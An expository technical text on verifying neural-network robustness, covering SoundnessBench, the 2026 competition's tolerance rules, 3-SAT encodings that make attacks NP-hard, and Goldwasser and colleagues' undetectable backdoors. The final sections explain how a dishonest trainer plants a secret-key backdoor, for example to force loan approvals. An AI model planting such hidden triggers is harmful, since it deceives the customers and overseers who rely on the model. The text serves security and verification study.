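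The ten inputs per network without a planted error are closer to the ordinary case. The attacks found no errors around any of these 260 inputs, and verifiers proved many of the balls around them safe. One version of NeuralSAT proved 17 of 20 balls safe on the two networks with four hidden layers, and the best result on the networks with one convolutional layer was 19 of 40. PGD found no errors in the balls proved safe because there were none. The unproved balls may also be safe, or they may contain errors that nobody planted.

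The scale is also much smaller than that of an image classifier. Each network memorised 20 random points over 5,000 passes, and no input had more than 75 coordinates. SoundnessBench therefore doesn't measure how often adversarial training hides errors in practice.

Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition describes a later version of the benchmark, which uses inputs with about 12,000 coordinates and has 60 properties on two networks, some with planted errors. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find errors, found none. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found 45, and Vibecheck, a verifier from another team, found 39. Plain PGD can therefore miss planted errors in inputs as large as real images, but other searches can find most of them. Ladner and colleagues describe the tasks as synthetic and do not explain how the errors were planted, so the result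 is little evidence about ordinary training.

### Errors within rounding distance of the boundary

When an adversarial example lies very close to the decision boundary, it can be unclear whether the network misclassifies it. Computers round the result of each operation, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different scores. One program may score the correct class 0.00001 above another class, while the other scores it 0.00001 below.

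Earlier editions of the competition allowed for this by accepting a claimed error that broke the rules by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that the tolerance changes the question. Suppose the smallest margin in a ball is 0.00005. One verifier can correctly prove the ball safe, while a second tool reports the point with that margin as an error. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the competition would count both answers as correct although they contradict each other.

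The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The submitted point must lie inside the allowed region exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment and place the result in one of three groups:

- If the output is wrong without any tolerance, the error is valid. The tool earns 10 points, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150.
- If the output is wrong only after allowing a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns 10 points, but its answer can't be used to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.
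- If neither holds, the claim is incorrect and costs 150 points.

A tool that claims an error bears the burden of proof, as in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) set out this rule in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

In the example above, the second tool receives its points and the first tool's proof still stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so its answer may differ from the exact result. Always using the same program makes the decision reproducible, but it can still be wrong in some borderline cases.

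The planted errors in the original SoundnessBench occupy a tiny part of the ball, but rounding does not explain them. The target lead of 0.01 is 100 times the output tolerance, and the distance of 0.00026 is more than 4,000 times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1.

### Satisfiability problems written as networks

Networks with hidden errors can also be constructed directly, without training. One method starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with v variables, each either true (1) or false (0), and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause or determine that none exist.

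A network with one hidden layer can encode the whole puzzle. For the clause above, a single ReLU unit computes

max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂),

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, as long as every variable is 0 or 1. The attacker may also choose values in between, so two more units per variable compute

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1),

which equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Define the margin as the sum of all these clause and distance terms, minus 0.5. Let the original input have 0.5 in every coordinate and let ε be 0.5, so the attacker can set each variable to anything from 0 to 1.

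With three or more variables, the original input is correctly classified, since its clause terms are all zero and its distance terms add up to at least 1.5. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the margin there is −0.5, so that assignment is an adversarial example. If no assignment does, the margin is at least 0.5 throughout the ball. This is because at least one clause fails at the assignment of zeros and ones nearest to any given point, so that clause's term is 1 there. Moving from the assignment back to the unrounded point lowers that term by no more than the distance terms rise, so the sum never falls below 1. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

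PGD can easily get stuck on such a network. At an assignment that satisfies all but one clause, the margin is 0.5. Any small change that lowers the failed clause's term raises the distance terms by at least as much, so no small change helps the attack, even if an assignment that satisfies every clause exists elsewhere in the ball.

Finding adversarial examples is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a problem whose solutions are easy to check but which no known method solves quickly in every case. A fast general method for 3-SAT would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check (the class NP), so finding adversarial examples is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient deterministic attack can find an adversarial example for every network that has one. The same holds for attacks with random restarts under a slightly stronger assumption. Better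 step sizes, losses or starting points can help on particular networks, but they can't remove this limit.

The 2026 competition included 100 networks that Edoardo Manino built on the same principle, half from puzzles with a solution and half from puzzles without one. The puzzles had between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Manino's version uses separate outputs for the clauses and the distance terms but needs the same number of hidden units as the construction above. Four verifiers solved all 100. SuperSimple found valid errors for 34 of the 50 solvable puzzles and lost points for incorrect answers on 14 instances.

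These results also illustrate how little we can infer about typical cases from NP-hardness. It means that any given efficient method fails on some networks as the problems grow, but those networks could be rare. Even among networks that encode logic puzzles, the best tools solved every random example of this size. A trained image classifier gets its weights from photographs, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would make it encode a hard puzzle. Attacks might work well on almost every network that engineers train, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

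### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography can be used to build networks whose adversarial examples are hard to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The network behaves normally, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change the network's answer on any input with a small perturbation. Their example is a bank's loan classifier, where changing the last few digits of the requested amount would guarantee approval.

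One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a check to an existing classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. To attack an input, the company replaces the signature part with a valid signature of the message.

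Anyone who finds an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ has found a valid signature without the key, and so has broken the signature scheme. This holds even for someone who can read the network's weights. If the original classifier is perfectly robust, the altered one has an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient attack, including PGD, can find any of them. Seeing examples of attacked inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones.

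The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This assumption is standard in cryptography and stronger than P ≠ NP. The added check need not make the network much deeper, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature schemes fit into a network with four layers. They do not disguise the check, so someone who inspects the weights might recognise it, even without being able to trigger it.

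Another construction is undetectable even from the weights. It applies to networks that compute cosines of random combinations of the input and then train only the output layer:

f(x) = Σ w_i·cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)).

An honest trainer draws each g_i from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a secret direction built in. Adding the key to x changes every g_i·x by close to a whole number plus one half. This is equivalent to shifting each cosine by about half a period, so every term changes sign and the prediction flips. The dishonest trainer only needs to tamper with the random numbers, so it can use the customer's data and run the rest of the training honestly.

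Distinguishing the two distributions efficiently would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer instead assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. In both backdoors, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the attack can find the key by subtraction. The signature version avoids this weakness.

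Goldwasser and colleagues describe these backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying robustness, and write that the reasoning extends to any robust training method, including future ones. That is true only if the method has an undetectable backdoor, and some methods cannot have one that is undetectable from the weights. Suppose training produces networks that interval bound propagation can prove safe, in little more time than it takes to run them. A backdoored network has an adversarial example near every input, so it would fail the same check if the backdoor's perturbation is within the certified radius. The check would then efficiently distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. The argument therefore applies more strongly to adversarially trained networks that nobody can verify than to networks trained on certified bounds.

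The customer can also weaken a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the network's answers, which prevents small changes from having a large effect. The noise must be much larger than the backdoor's perturbation, but too much noise makes the classifier less accurate. A company that knows the noise level in advance can defeat this defense by designing a backdoor with larger perturbations.

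Someone has to plant these backdoors. Honest training uses random numbers from the ordinary distribution, and nothing in it favors producing a signature check, so the theorems are not evidence that an ordinary adversarially trained network contains errors of this kind. But a customer who gets a network from an untrusted source cannot conclude that it is robust just because every known attack fails, since it may still have an adversarial example near every input.
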